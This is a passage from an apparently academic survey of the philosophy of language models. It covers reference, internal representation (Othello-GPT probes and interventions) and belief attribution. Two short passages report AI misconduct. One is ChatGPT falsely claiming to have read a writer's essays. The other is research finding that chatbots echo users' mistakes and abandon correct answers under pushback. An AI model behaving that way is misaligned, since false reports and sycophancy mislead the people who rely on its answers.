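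A requirement about intentions is harder to assess. The plausible version requires an implicit intention to use a word as others use it, which children have and ants don't. Requiring speakers to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs would wrongly exclude Luke. Requiring a conscious decision to follow their community's usage would wrongly exclude small children, who refer to things without ever thinking about linguistic communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have the implicit intention, and they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

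Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Kripke never held that history without intentions fixes reference. Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend, at that point, to refer to whatever the previous user referred to. Ostertag also argues that history alone does not explain reference. Oxygen is part of H₂O, so it has been present whenever people have used "water" in the presence of H₂O, and the word's history cannot explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, since what they count as water varies with the task. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept ordinary water, but one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes may not.

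The oxygen example raises a difficulty about how "water" first got its reference. The thoughts and interests of early speakers may have fixed it. A model only has to take over a word that already refers to something, so it could inherit the reference even if history alone could not have established it. Kripke's requirement is the greater obstacle because it concerns how a word passes to a new user.

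### Whether a new user must intend to defer

According to Ostertag, a 2024 paper by Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch denies that deference to the community is essential to reference. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) goes further and argues that even people's words do not get their meaning from the speaker's intentions.

Much of their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." In a quiz she would lose the point, because she has said something false about rats, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić conclude that intending to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it. On their view, the word a speaker uses depends on which item her mind selected from its vocabulary, and on whether that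 item descends through a chain of users from the moment somebody coined the word. For example, English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment, which goes back through French to Arabic, and one for a noise, which comes from Middle English. A speaker who says "racket" uses whichever one her mind selected.

They argue that language models select words in a similar way. During training, the activations for "racket" move in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when words like "din" and "banging" are. Studies of earlier models found that they separated the senses of a word. On this account, a model does not even have to belong to the community or take part in its conventions, as long as its output fits them. Similarly, a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

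Slips of the tongue show that a speaker can use a word without intending to use it on that occasion. But Kripke's requirement is about learning the word. The speaker who says "rats" by mistake probably learned it from other people and meant to use it as they did, so that general intention may still be necessary. In Stone and Stojnić's account of learning, a hearer instead works out whether a sound belongs to a word she already knows or to a new one. The case for models depends much more on that account than on the slips.

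### Grindrod's two routes

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, tries to avoid the problem by using a theory of how words come to be about things, instead of a theory of how thoughts and perceptions do. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality". Grindrod thinks that models fail the conditions for mental intentionality but can still use words meaningfully.

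He denies them mental intentionality on the basis of teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on what it, or the system producing it, was selected to do. Pretraining selects for predicting words, which he regards as a task about relations between words. He argues that a model could do equally well on text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. Later training may reward true answers, but he finds it odd that a relatively minor stage should make the difference when pretraining produced most of the abilities that raised the question. The premise that pretraining produced most of those abilities fitted the models of 2024 better than it would fit a model that owed much of its ability to later training. Coelho Mollo and Millière also dispute his claim about pretraining in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They hold that in some domains prediction may select for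 internal states that track what generates the text.

For words, Grindrod starts with Gareth Evans, who in 1982 described names as belonging to practices. A naming practice includes the information people associate with the name's bearer, some of which may be false. Evans divided participants into producers, who can recognise the bearer and add new information, and consumers, who use the name by drawing on information already in circulation. Everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" for the philosopher today is a consumer, and they still refer to him.

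Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of this sort. They store a great deal of the relevant information and can rephrase it or expand on it when asked. Even fairly early models gave promising results in tests of whether they could tell that the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" stand for a person, a place and an organisation. So models can refer, but they depend on producers to keep the practice connected to the world. A system that could recognise people in photographs might also do some of a producer's work, but that would be a reason to revise his description of models, not his theory.

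Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which bearer of a shared name they mean. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that later text could settle the matter instead. If a passage uses the name "Aristotle" and goes on to discuss Plato and logic, for example, the name refers to the philosopher and not to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. This helps only when the surrounding text favours one person, but human readers have the same difficulty when it doesn't.

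Grindrod's other argument follows Ruth Millikan, who explains words much as a biologist explains organs. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. Statements, for instance, persist because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word gets its function and meaning from this history, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. If ants happen to trace a word in the sand, its function plays no part in explaining why they did so. Grindrod argues that the function does help explain why a model produces the word, because the model has learned from a vast record of people using words for their purposes.

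He does not extend this to a bigram model, which chooses each word by looking only at the one before it. He thinks such a program captures too little of why people use the words they do. But it is hard to say how much is enough. A bigram model writes "stamp" after "postage" because people found that phrase useful, so the word's function helps explain its output too. Stone and Stojnić set a lower threshold. They would accept that a mindless program produces meaningful output if it retrieves relevant passages and joins them with simple paraphrases.

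### Removing the human-specific parts of the theory

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argued for externalism about AI systems before ChatGPT appeared. They hold that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that philosophers should replace the human-specific conditions with more abstract ones.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a bank customer named Lucie a score of 550. The bank refuses her a mortgage, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find out by inspecting the calculations. The programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same network might have estimated people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever therefore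 start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history, much as Luke's word is about Peano. They then look for an abstract counterpart to the way people first attach a name to something.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that such revisions may be unnecessary, because standard externalism already looks plausible for language models. Revising the theory is also risky, because anyone who drops conditions until a machine satisfies the rest can make almost anything refer. Cappelen and Dever recognise that they need a principle for deciding which conditions to keep, and they propose one that prioritises the knowledge interpreters can gain. That makes sense for Lucie, who wants to learn something from her score. But it also ties the score's content to the needs of the people reading it, which is an odd basis for saying that the system means something independently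 of them.

### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024) are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, they respond to Mandelkern and Linzen but share one of the motives for the externalist view. If a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", people should be able to call the sentence false, and not just false on some reader's interpretation. Stone and Stojnić make the same point with a 2025 conversation in which ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, though it had not retrieved them. Anyone who criticises ChatGPT's claim as false has to grant that it means something.

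Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist argument for a narrow class of words, mainly names. They think it works less well for "democracy" or "love", which they trace to concepts rather than to objects at the start of a causal chain. They also ask where a model is when it writes "here", and whom it means by "us". Søgaard suggests a way to accommodate part of this objection. In his theory, communicative chains fix the reference of names, while internal world models fix the reference of others, such as colour words.

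Stone and Stojnić argue that once the connection between clauses is clear, linguistic rules fix what a pronoun refers to, regardless of the speaker's intentions. On their account, "him" in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" refers to Phil if Liz is reacting to what Phil did, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things done to Stanley. This would cover many pronouns in a chatbot's output, but it does not explain what "here" refers to.

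The more basic objection is that only people refer, not words. Baggio and Murphy hold that a speaker's mental states determine how her words refer, and that Luke's message differs from the ants' trail in how readers respond to it. This view is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the argument for names. They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. But Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, since accidental trails have no history of people using them to refer. The example supports the externalist emphasis on history at least as well as it supports internalism.

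Baggio and Murphy end by considering whether the characters that models play, rather than the models themselves, might be members of a linguistic community. A persona can at least appear to have intentions. But they doubt that this gives it a location for "here" to pick out, and its apparent intentions may not be the kind Kripke required.

### Reference without understanding or belief

If the account is right, a model's sentences can be meaningful, and true or false, because their words keep the reference people gave them. The account covers names that models take from human text, but it needs a further explanation for names that a model coins itself.

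A speaker can refer to something while understanding very little about it. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" for this reason, and they stress that meeting it does not require a mind. A meaningful sentence also does not show that its producer believes it. For example, the speaker who says that rats belong to the family Felidae does not believe that they do.

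Externalists can still apply their theory to beliefs. Luke's belief that Peano proved the theorem is about Peano for much the same reason that his message is. If a model has an internal state that works as a belief, the history of the words it learned from might help determine what that belief is about. But that history would not show that the model has such a state.

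## Internal states that represent the world

The history of a word like "Peano" can't tell us what happens inside a model that uses it. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's activations, and they also need some idea of what would make an activation a representation. Philosophers have competing theories of this. Instead of choosing one, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the leading theories and argue that language models meet them all:

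1. The system has internal states that carry information about the world.
2. Those states help cause what the system does.
3. They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
4. The relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent.
5. The states owe their ability to carry information to a process of selection, as an animal's perceptual states do.

The strategy lets readers who accept only one of the theories check the condition that matters to them. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that some conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet a few of them. They think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

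### Information about the board

In 1981, Fred Dretske based a theory of representation on the way one thing carries information about another, as a thermometer does about the temperature. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that *p* only if, under suitable background conditions, *p* is certain given the state (P(p | state) = 1). Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more likely (P(p | state) > P(p)). Probes are a natural test of whether a model's internal states meet either condition.

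Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built for *Emergent World Representations*. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The record of a game lists the squares played, such as F5 D6 C3, but not the colours of the discs, and a disc can change colour several times.

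Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in such lists. The model started with random weights and had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can move to. They gave it no information about the board, such as the fact that C4 lies next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in games outside its training data, compared with 93 percent before training.

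To check that the model had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. That rules out memorising whole games, but the model may still have seen some of the positions in training, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

The researchers then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. Probes of the same kind had an error rate of about 26 percent on an untrained copy of the network, so training had evidently made the state of the board much easier to recover.

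This result is modest on its own. The list of moves already carries complete information about the board, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from it, so a state that only stored the list would meet Dretske's definition. The definition also makes error impossible, because a state that guarantees *p* cannot occur when *p* is false. Dretske's response was that a state continues to represent whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, even if it later occurs when that thing is absent.

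### Whether the model uses the information

Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that a representation must also have causal powers. As with grammatical number, a successful probe does not show that an internal state has them. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that Othello-GPT's activations record only the moves so far, and that the probe has learned the rules of Othello from its own training. The probe could then work out the board position even though the model never had.

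They use a simplified example to explain how an intervention could help. Suppose one number in the activations for a square is 1 when the square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Researchers could give the model a game in which the square is black, change the 1 to −1, and see whether the model predicts the moves that would be legal if the square were white.

In the real model the information is spread over many numbers. Li and colleagues therefore used the probe to tell them how to change the activations. If *x* is the model's current activations and *B′* is the board they want it to respond to, they applied this rule repeatedly:

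x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading of the activations, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. Each step moves the activations towards a state the probe would read as B′. Changing only one layer was unlikely to work, because later layers draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. So Li and colleagues made the change in a chosen layer and repeated it in every later layer.

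One intervention changed square E6 from white to black in the model's representation of the board. This can change which moves are legal, because every move in Othello must capture at least one disc. If Black has a disc at one end of a line and White has the disc in the middle, Black can play at the other end, but if the middle disc is also black, the move is illegal unless it captures along another line. After the interventions, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even where the moves it now favoured were illegal in the actual game. The method also worked with boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on its representation of the position, because no record of a legal game could have taught it what to do on an impossible board.

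The probes that reached an error rate of 1.7 percent were nonlinear, so they could combine the activations in complicated ways before giving an answer. Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed amount and add up the results, never had an error rate below 20 percent. One could reasonably suspect that the nonlinear probes were computing part of the answer rather than just reading it from the activations.

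*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt using the same trained model. Linear probes succeed if they look for the current player's discs and the opponent's, instead of black and white discs. The players alternate, so the activations for a black disc reverse each turn, and a linear probe for "black" fails. This encoding makes sense because the rule about legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs". A linear probe is too simple to work out the rules of Othello, so its success is better evidence that the model has done so. Researchers could also change the model's predictions by just adding a list of numbers to its activations.

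In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models of different designs, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello and reported accuracies of up to 99 percent in linking internal states to the board without labelled examples. The models also learned similar features of the board. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one small network. But because all these models were trained on Othello, the result is evidence of what predicting sequences can produce, not of what a chatbot represents when someone asks it for the capital of Australia.

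The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for part of a language model to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT meets the first two conditions, since probes show that its activations carry information about the board and interventions show that the model uses it. Li and colleagues also make the model respond as if the disc on E6 were black when it is really white. It seems natural to call this misrepresentation, but doing so requires a reason to think that the model's internal state is supposed to match the actual board.

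There is more recent evidence that internal representations affect the output of full-sized language models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in 2025 researchers traced chains of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words became active before it wrote the line ending in one of them. It also used many of the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Unlike a test on one square of a board, these studies show how representations work together.

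### Patterns of reasoning

Fodor held that representations must cause behaviour roughly as beliefs and desires do in ordinary explanations. Someone who wants milk and believes that the corner shop is shut will go to another shop. A state that made her walk in circles whenever the shop was shut would carry information and affect her behaviour, but we wouldn't call it a belief about the shop.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of this condition in research on world models. They are cautious about Othello-GPT because the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows only some sequences of moves. A model could learn them without representing any physical causes. They also accept that a model can predict well even if its world model is incoherent.

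Goldstein and Levinstein put more weight on a 2024 experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues. In a simplified version, a machine switches between two hidden modes, printing mostly 0 in the first and mostly 1 in the second. Someone who sees only the digits should become fairly confident after 0 0 0 that the machine is in the first mode, and less confident after 0 1 0. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from processes of this kind. The networks' activations formed a geometrical pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The activations also carried information about possible futures beyond the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein interpret them as something like degrees of confidence about a process the network could not observe.

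Another example is arithmetic on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on this kind of arithmetic, with a larger number in place of twelve. The network first memorised the answers, scoring perfectly on its training problems and badly on new ones. Much later in training, it learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by moving along it. Its score on new problems rose, and the parts that had stored the answers disappeared.

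These results are good evidence that networks can learn a general method instead of a list of answers. They are weaker evidence that a chatbot reasons as people do, because the networks in both experiments trained on narrow, artificial tasks, and neither had to combine beliefs about different subjects or use them for anything beyond prediction.

Some evidence comes from how a chatbot applies an everyday concept. Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about objects and asked whether each one was, for instance, a mop. People care whether somebody made the object for wiping up water, but this matters less to them when they know that the object has a handle and something absorbent on the end. GPT-4's judgements followed a similar pattern, but Musker and Pavlick declined to conclude that it had a causal model of mops, because they had only its answers as evidence.

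### Places and dates

On structuralist theories, a set of internal states represents something partly by resembling it in structure, as the distances between dots on a map resemble the distances between towns. Goldstein and Levinstein use experiments on words for colours and directions to argue that language models meet this condition. The most striking resemblance they describe, from a study of place and time by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, appears in their discussion of patterns of reasoning.

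Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activations of Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text, as the models processed the names of places and events. They then trained linear probes on these activations to estimate each place's location and each event's date. For names left out of the probes' training, the estimated locations formed a recognisable map of the world when plotted, and the estimated dates put the events in roughly chronological order. Cities and landmarks shared one system of coordinates, and the results changed little with the wording around the names. Some individual neurons also tracked location or date.

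This shows that the models' activations contain much organised geographical information. But for the reason Othello-GPT illustrates, successful probes do not establish that a model uses this information to answer a question such as which of two cities is further north. There is also some doubt about what the map represents. Writers mention Lyon together with Grenoble more often than with Osaka, so a model that learned which names tend to go together might arrange them somewhat like a map. Those patterns exist largely because of where the cities are, but a sceptic can still say that the model represents the patterns and that the resemblance to the Earth is a by-product.

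Structural likeness alone can't settle what an internal state represents, since different things can stand in the same relations to each other. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that other conditions may also be needed. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, noting that it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of objects. They hold that we also have to know how a state is connected to the world and what it is for.

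### Training as selection

The fifth condition comes from teleosemantics, which Karen Neander illustrates with the toad. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and their ancestors with such states caught more flies. The states therefore represent small, dark, moving objects, and a state that occurs when no such object is present is mistaken. This supplies the standard of correctness that Dretske's notion of information lacks.

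Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role for a model as natural selection does for an animal. Developers repeatedly adjust a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and arrangements of weights that help to reduce them tend to persist. The weights produce the activations, just as a toad's inherited visual system produces its perceptual states. Genetic mutations are random, whereas training calculates which way to change each weight, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter. Both processes make it meaningful to say that something is working properly or malfunctioning.

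Evolution also works on a population whose members reproduce, whereas training usually modifies a single network. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this by asking whether information helped a system to persist or to reproduce. On their account, a state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
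2. A process of evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some models' internal states are about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them, but not that the models understand anything. They compare this to an animal's cortex, where groups of neurons may represent edges in a scene without knowing what edges are.

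The clearest objection, from Grindrod, is that pretraining selects only for predicting words. This is one way to understand the claim that language models are only stochastic parrots.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model continue a physics textbook correctly. The toad example supports this reply. Natural selection favours toads that leave more offspring, but the toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than offspring, because detecting these objects is how toads feed and survive to reproduce. Similarly, training rewarded Othello-GPT only for predicting moves, but the state of the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking the board is an effective way to predict them.

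The reply shows that a text-prediction objective does not rule out representations of the world, but not how often prediction selects for them. Othello is a favourable case because a few exact rules connect the board with the next move. In ordinary writing, the next word depends on the facts, but also on what the author believes, what she wants to emphasise and what other people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore present their argument from pretraining as tentative and think it is most plausible in formally constrained domains. The Othello case is also limited because researchers generated most of the games on a computer, so the "world" that the model represents is the state of an abstract game, not a physical board.

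### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about posttraining, in which developers reward factual accuracy among other things. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. In pretraining, it succeeds by matching the text, even if a careless writer has put Sydney. When developers train it to answer accurately, it succeeds by saying "Canberra", because that is the capital. If a state persists through this training because it helps the model give true answers, that state has the function of carrying information about the world.

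This argument depends on what posttraining rewards. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, and many raters prefer answers that are agreeable or well written. Training might therefore keep a state because it tracks what raters approve of rather than what is true. The argument can survive this problem, since a state can have a function that it performs imperfectly, and raters who check facts do favour true answers on average. The problem is also smaller where developers can test an answer without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running code. But to establish a state's function, one needs to know which feature of the answers explains why training kept it, and the developers' stated aims aren't enough to show that.

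Grindrod objected that posttraining seems too minor to determine whether a model's internal states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that he confuses this question with the question of why models are so capable, which they don't use posttraining to explain. Many simple organisms have meaningful internal states, and a complicated system could produce impressive results without any. A short period of training can matter a great deal if it changes what counts as success.

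Suppose one model is trained in the usual way, and a computer generating weights at random happens to give a second model exactly the same ones. The two would respond identically to every prompt, probe and intervention. Because Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasize history, they say that only the first model's activations can refer to the world, though even brief training could begin to change this for the second. They follow the standard teleosemantic verdict on a human duplicate that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

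Accepting this verdict means accepting that examining a model's activations can never be enough to show that they represent something. Anyone who finds the verdict absurd has a reason to drop the fifth condition and rely on the other four. The example makes little practical difference to existing models, because all of them have a training history, but it does matter to what researchers mean by "represent". To predict how a model will behave, researchers need to know what its states do now, and the lucky duplicate would be just as predictable as the original.

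Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that models represent features of the world for which people have no concepts, since models have a very different training history from ours and may divide things up differently. Othello-GPT is a modest example. Researchers who used linear probes to look for "black" and "white" concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board. They missed that it was using "mine" and "theirs", because a probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for.

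### Connections without senses

Bender and Koller objected that a system trained only on text has no way to connect words with things. Some causal theories of representation seem to support this objection. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it represents only that twin because light from that twin caused the image. Cats similarly cause people's perceptual experiences of cats, but they never act so directly on a text-only model.

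Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the causal chain can be longer. Cats lead people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's activations. People depend on such chains too. As Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, most of us have never been near enriched uranium and have learned about it from others, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

However, cats are only one cause of cat text. Writers' beliefs about cats, cartoons and other cat text also cause it, so a causal chain from cats to a model's state doesn't explain why the state is about cats instead of something nearer in the chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition is meant to explain this: the state is about cats if training preserved it because it carried information about cats.

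Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. They borrow an example from Dennis Stampe, who proposed a causal theory of representation in 1977. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm. The reading represents the storm, although neither causes the other. So a theory of representation has to allow several kinds of causal connection, and an indirect connection through text might be one of them. The example helps less with the question of whether the meaning belongs to the system itself. People build barometers and use them to forecast the weather, so one could argue that the reading represents a storm only to people.

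A capable enough system might also form hypotheses about what produced the text it receives, much as scientists infer things they cannot see. Goldstein and Levinstein admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this explicitly, though they think the experiment with hidden processes provides some support. They have no firm opinion about Bender and Koller's octopus. The octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict much of what people will say about it. Whether the octopus meets the other four conditions depends on details the story leaves out.

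Finally, they point out that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images with much the same kind of network as a text-only model. If images supply the missing connection, the sceptic has found a limitation of text-only training data, not of language models as such.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images supply it by themselves. They discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Training rewarded it for correct matches and not for being right about anything in the pictures, so its states may have no function beyond matching. Attaching a robot to a language model does not necessarily help either. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but the developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. Its internal states therefore gained no new function, and on this account they refer to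 nothing new. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, instructions and movements together. Some of their internal states persist through training because they help the robot choose successful actions.

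## Beliefs attributed to explain what models do

Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs to language models from their behavior, as we do with people. If a woman takes an umbrella on a clear morning, her friends can conclude that she expects rain without examining her brain. People attributed beliefs to one another in this way long before they knew about neurons. If these philosophers are right, we don't need a probe to find out whether a model has beliefs, although probes might still show how it comes to behave as it does.

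### Interpretationism

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational believer explains or predicts its behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

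An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. According to Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, a person believes that P if she is inclined to do things that would generally get her what she wants in a world where P and the rest of her beliefs are true. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a chatbot agrees. The chatbot might believe this and want to tell the truth, or it might believe that the capital is Canberra and want to please the user. Both hypotheses predict the same reply, so the interpreter has to look at other conversations, such as ones in which the user has expressed no opinion. Stone and Stojnić cite research on such cases, in which chatbots often repeated users' mistaken assumptions and gave up correct answers when challenged.

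Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three criteria to decide whether beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well. The explanation should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but it doesn't predict when an apple will want to fall. Explaining a person's behaviour by her desire for coffee works better, because it predicts that she will stop after a few cups and want more the next day. Physics could in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

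Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models resemble the coffee drinker more than the apple. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's characteristics, a model might write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of training data and weights would be correct but almost impossible to use. We can explain the answer much more easily by supposing that the model believes what the user said about Lu and has some general beliefs about professors. This kind of explanation can work even when the model makes something up. If the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu contradicted each other badly enough, the explanation would stop being useful. If that happened on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude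 that the model had no beliefs.

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, shows how attributing beliefs can fail. It turned users' remarks into questions by simple pattern matching. Users might naturally have credited it with beliefs, but its rules predict its output better, including its mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that research on the internal workings of language models will produce explanations that are equally easy to use. They may be right about models as a whole, but researchers could still find a simple rule behind a particular kind of answer, which would weaken the case for using beliefs to explain those answers.

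### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists hold that to have a belief is to have certain tendencies to act and react. Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes three kinds. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has behavioural dispositions, such as saying "Canberra" when asked to name the capital. She has cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that an embassy is in Canberra when she hears that it is in the Australian capital. She also has phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if a map shows the parliament in Sydney.

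A chatbot has many of the relevant behavioural dispositions if it names Canberra when asked directly, relies on that fact in other answers where it matters, and rarely contradicts it. Cognitive dispositions are harder to establish. Writing the right conclusion about the embassy does not show that one of the chatbot's internal states led to another as one thought leads to another. There is also no agreed way to find out whether a model has conscious experiences.

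Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that on Schwitzgebel's view, a system with the behavioural and cognitive dispositions but no phenomenal ones would be a borderline case of a believer. They prefer what they call narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience. They argue that if intelligent aliens made contact, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The example shows that we can be more confident about beliefs than about consciousness, but not that there can be beliefs without consciousness, since the aliens might have both.

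Their main examples are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and gave each resident a backstory. The program recorded each resident's observations as sentences in a file, used GPT-3.5 to rate their importance, and had the model plan the next day from the important ones. One resident's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do, and took their answers into account in its plans.

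Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would be very hard to explain all these conversations without mentioning the goal of holding a party. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable version of interpretationism and narrow dispositionalism. The Smallville agents are an unusually favourable case, because their goals and observations are sentences that anyone can read, and the program specifies how those sentences affect what the agents do. An ordinary chatbot has no such record by default. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a language model alone cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans, so the beliefs they attribute belong to the whole program rather than the model inside it.

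They also accept that narrow dispositionalism can attribute beliefs to much simpler systems. On some versions, a program that learns by trial and error has beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. Because such simple systems can qualify, we learn less about a chatbot from being told that it has beliefs in this sense.

### Models as libraries

Interpretationists compare explanations, so the case for attributing beliefs to models depends on what else could explain their behaviour. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism. Bibliotechnists hold that models pass on knowledge that people have written down, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

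If bibliotechnism is true, a model's words can have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her sentence has basic meaning, because a person with beliefs and intentions wrote it. A photocopy of the page has derivative meaning, because it comes from her original, and it would have that meaning even if the page had blown into a faulty photocopier by accident. But language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original sentence to copy.

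Lederman and Mahowald reply that each word of a new sentence can inherit its meaning separately, but something must also bind the words into a meaningful sentence. They imagine a program that picks words at random from its data. If it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have a meaning, but they think the sentence would not, because the arrangement would be accidental. They contrast this with a program that takes a human sentence and swaps in a different name. If it printed "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence would be false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentences it receives.

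Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility, since grammatical structure is not enough in general. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. A sentence is intelligible in their sense if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Their rough test is that a model should produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Current models clearly produce intelligible text, and it is hard to see how a model could learn to do so from gibberish.

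If this account works, a model can write new and meaningful sentences without beliefs. Anyone who takes fluent, original text as proof of a mind therefore has to explain why this simpler account fails.

### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald think that when a model makes up a name, the name may not inherit its reference from the training data. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 chose the name "Marion Starlight" and described someone who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the name could not have inherited that reference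 from the training data. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that even the things it names did not exist before.

Lederman and Mahowald draw on a standard theory from Saul Kripke, which says that introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended its new name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, the theory easily explains why the name refers to him. If models have no intentions, we have to find a human intention that could explain the reference, change the theory, or deny that the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that coined names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

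They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the name its reference:

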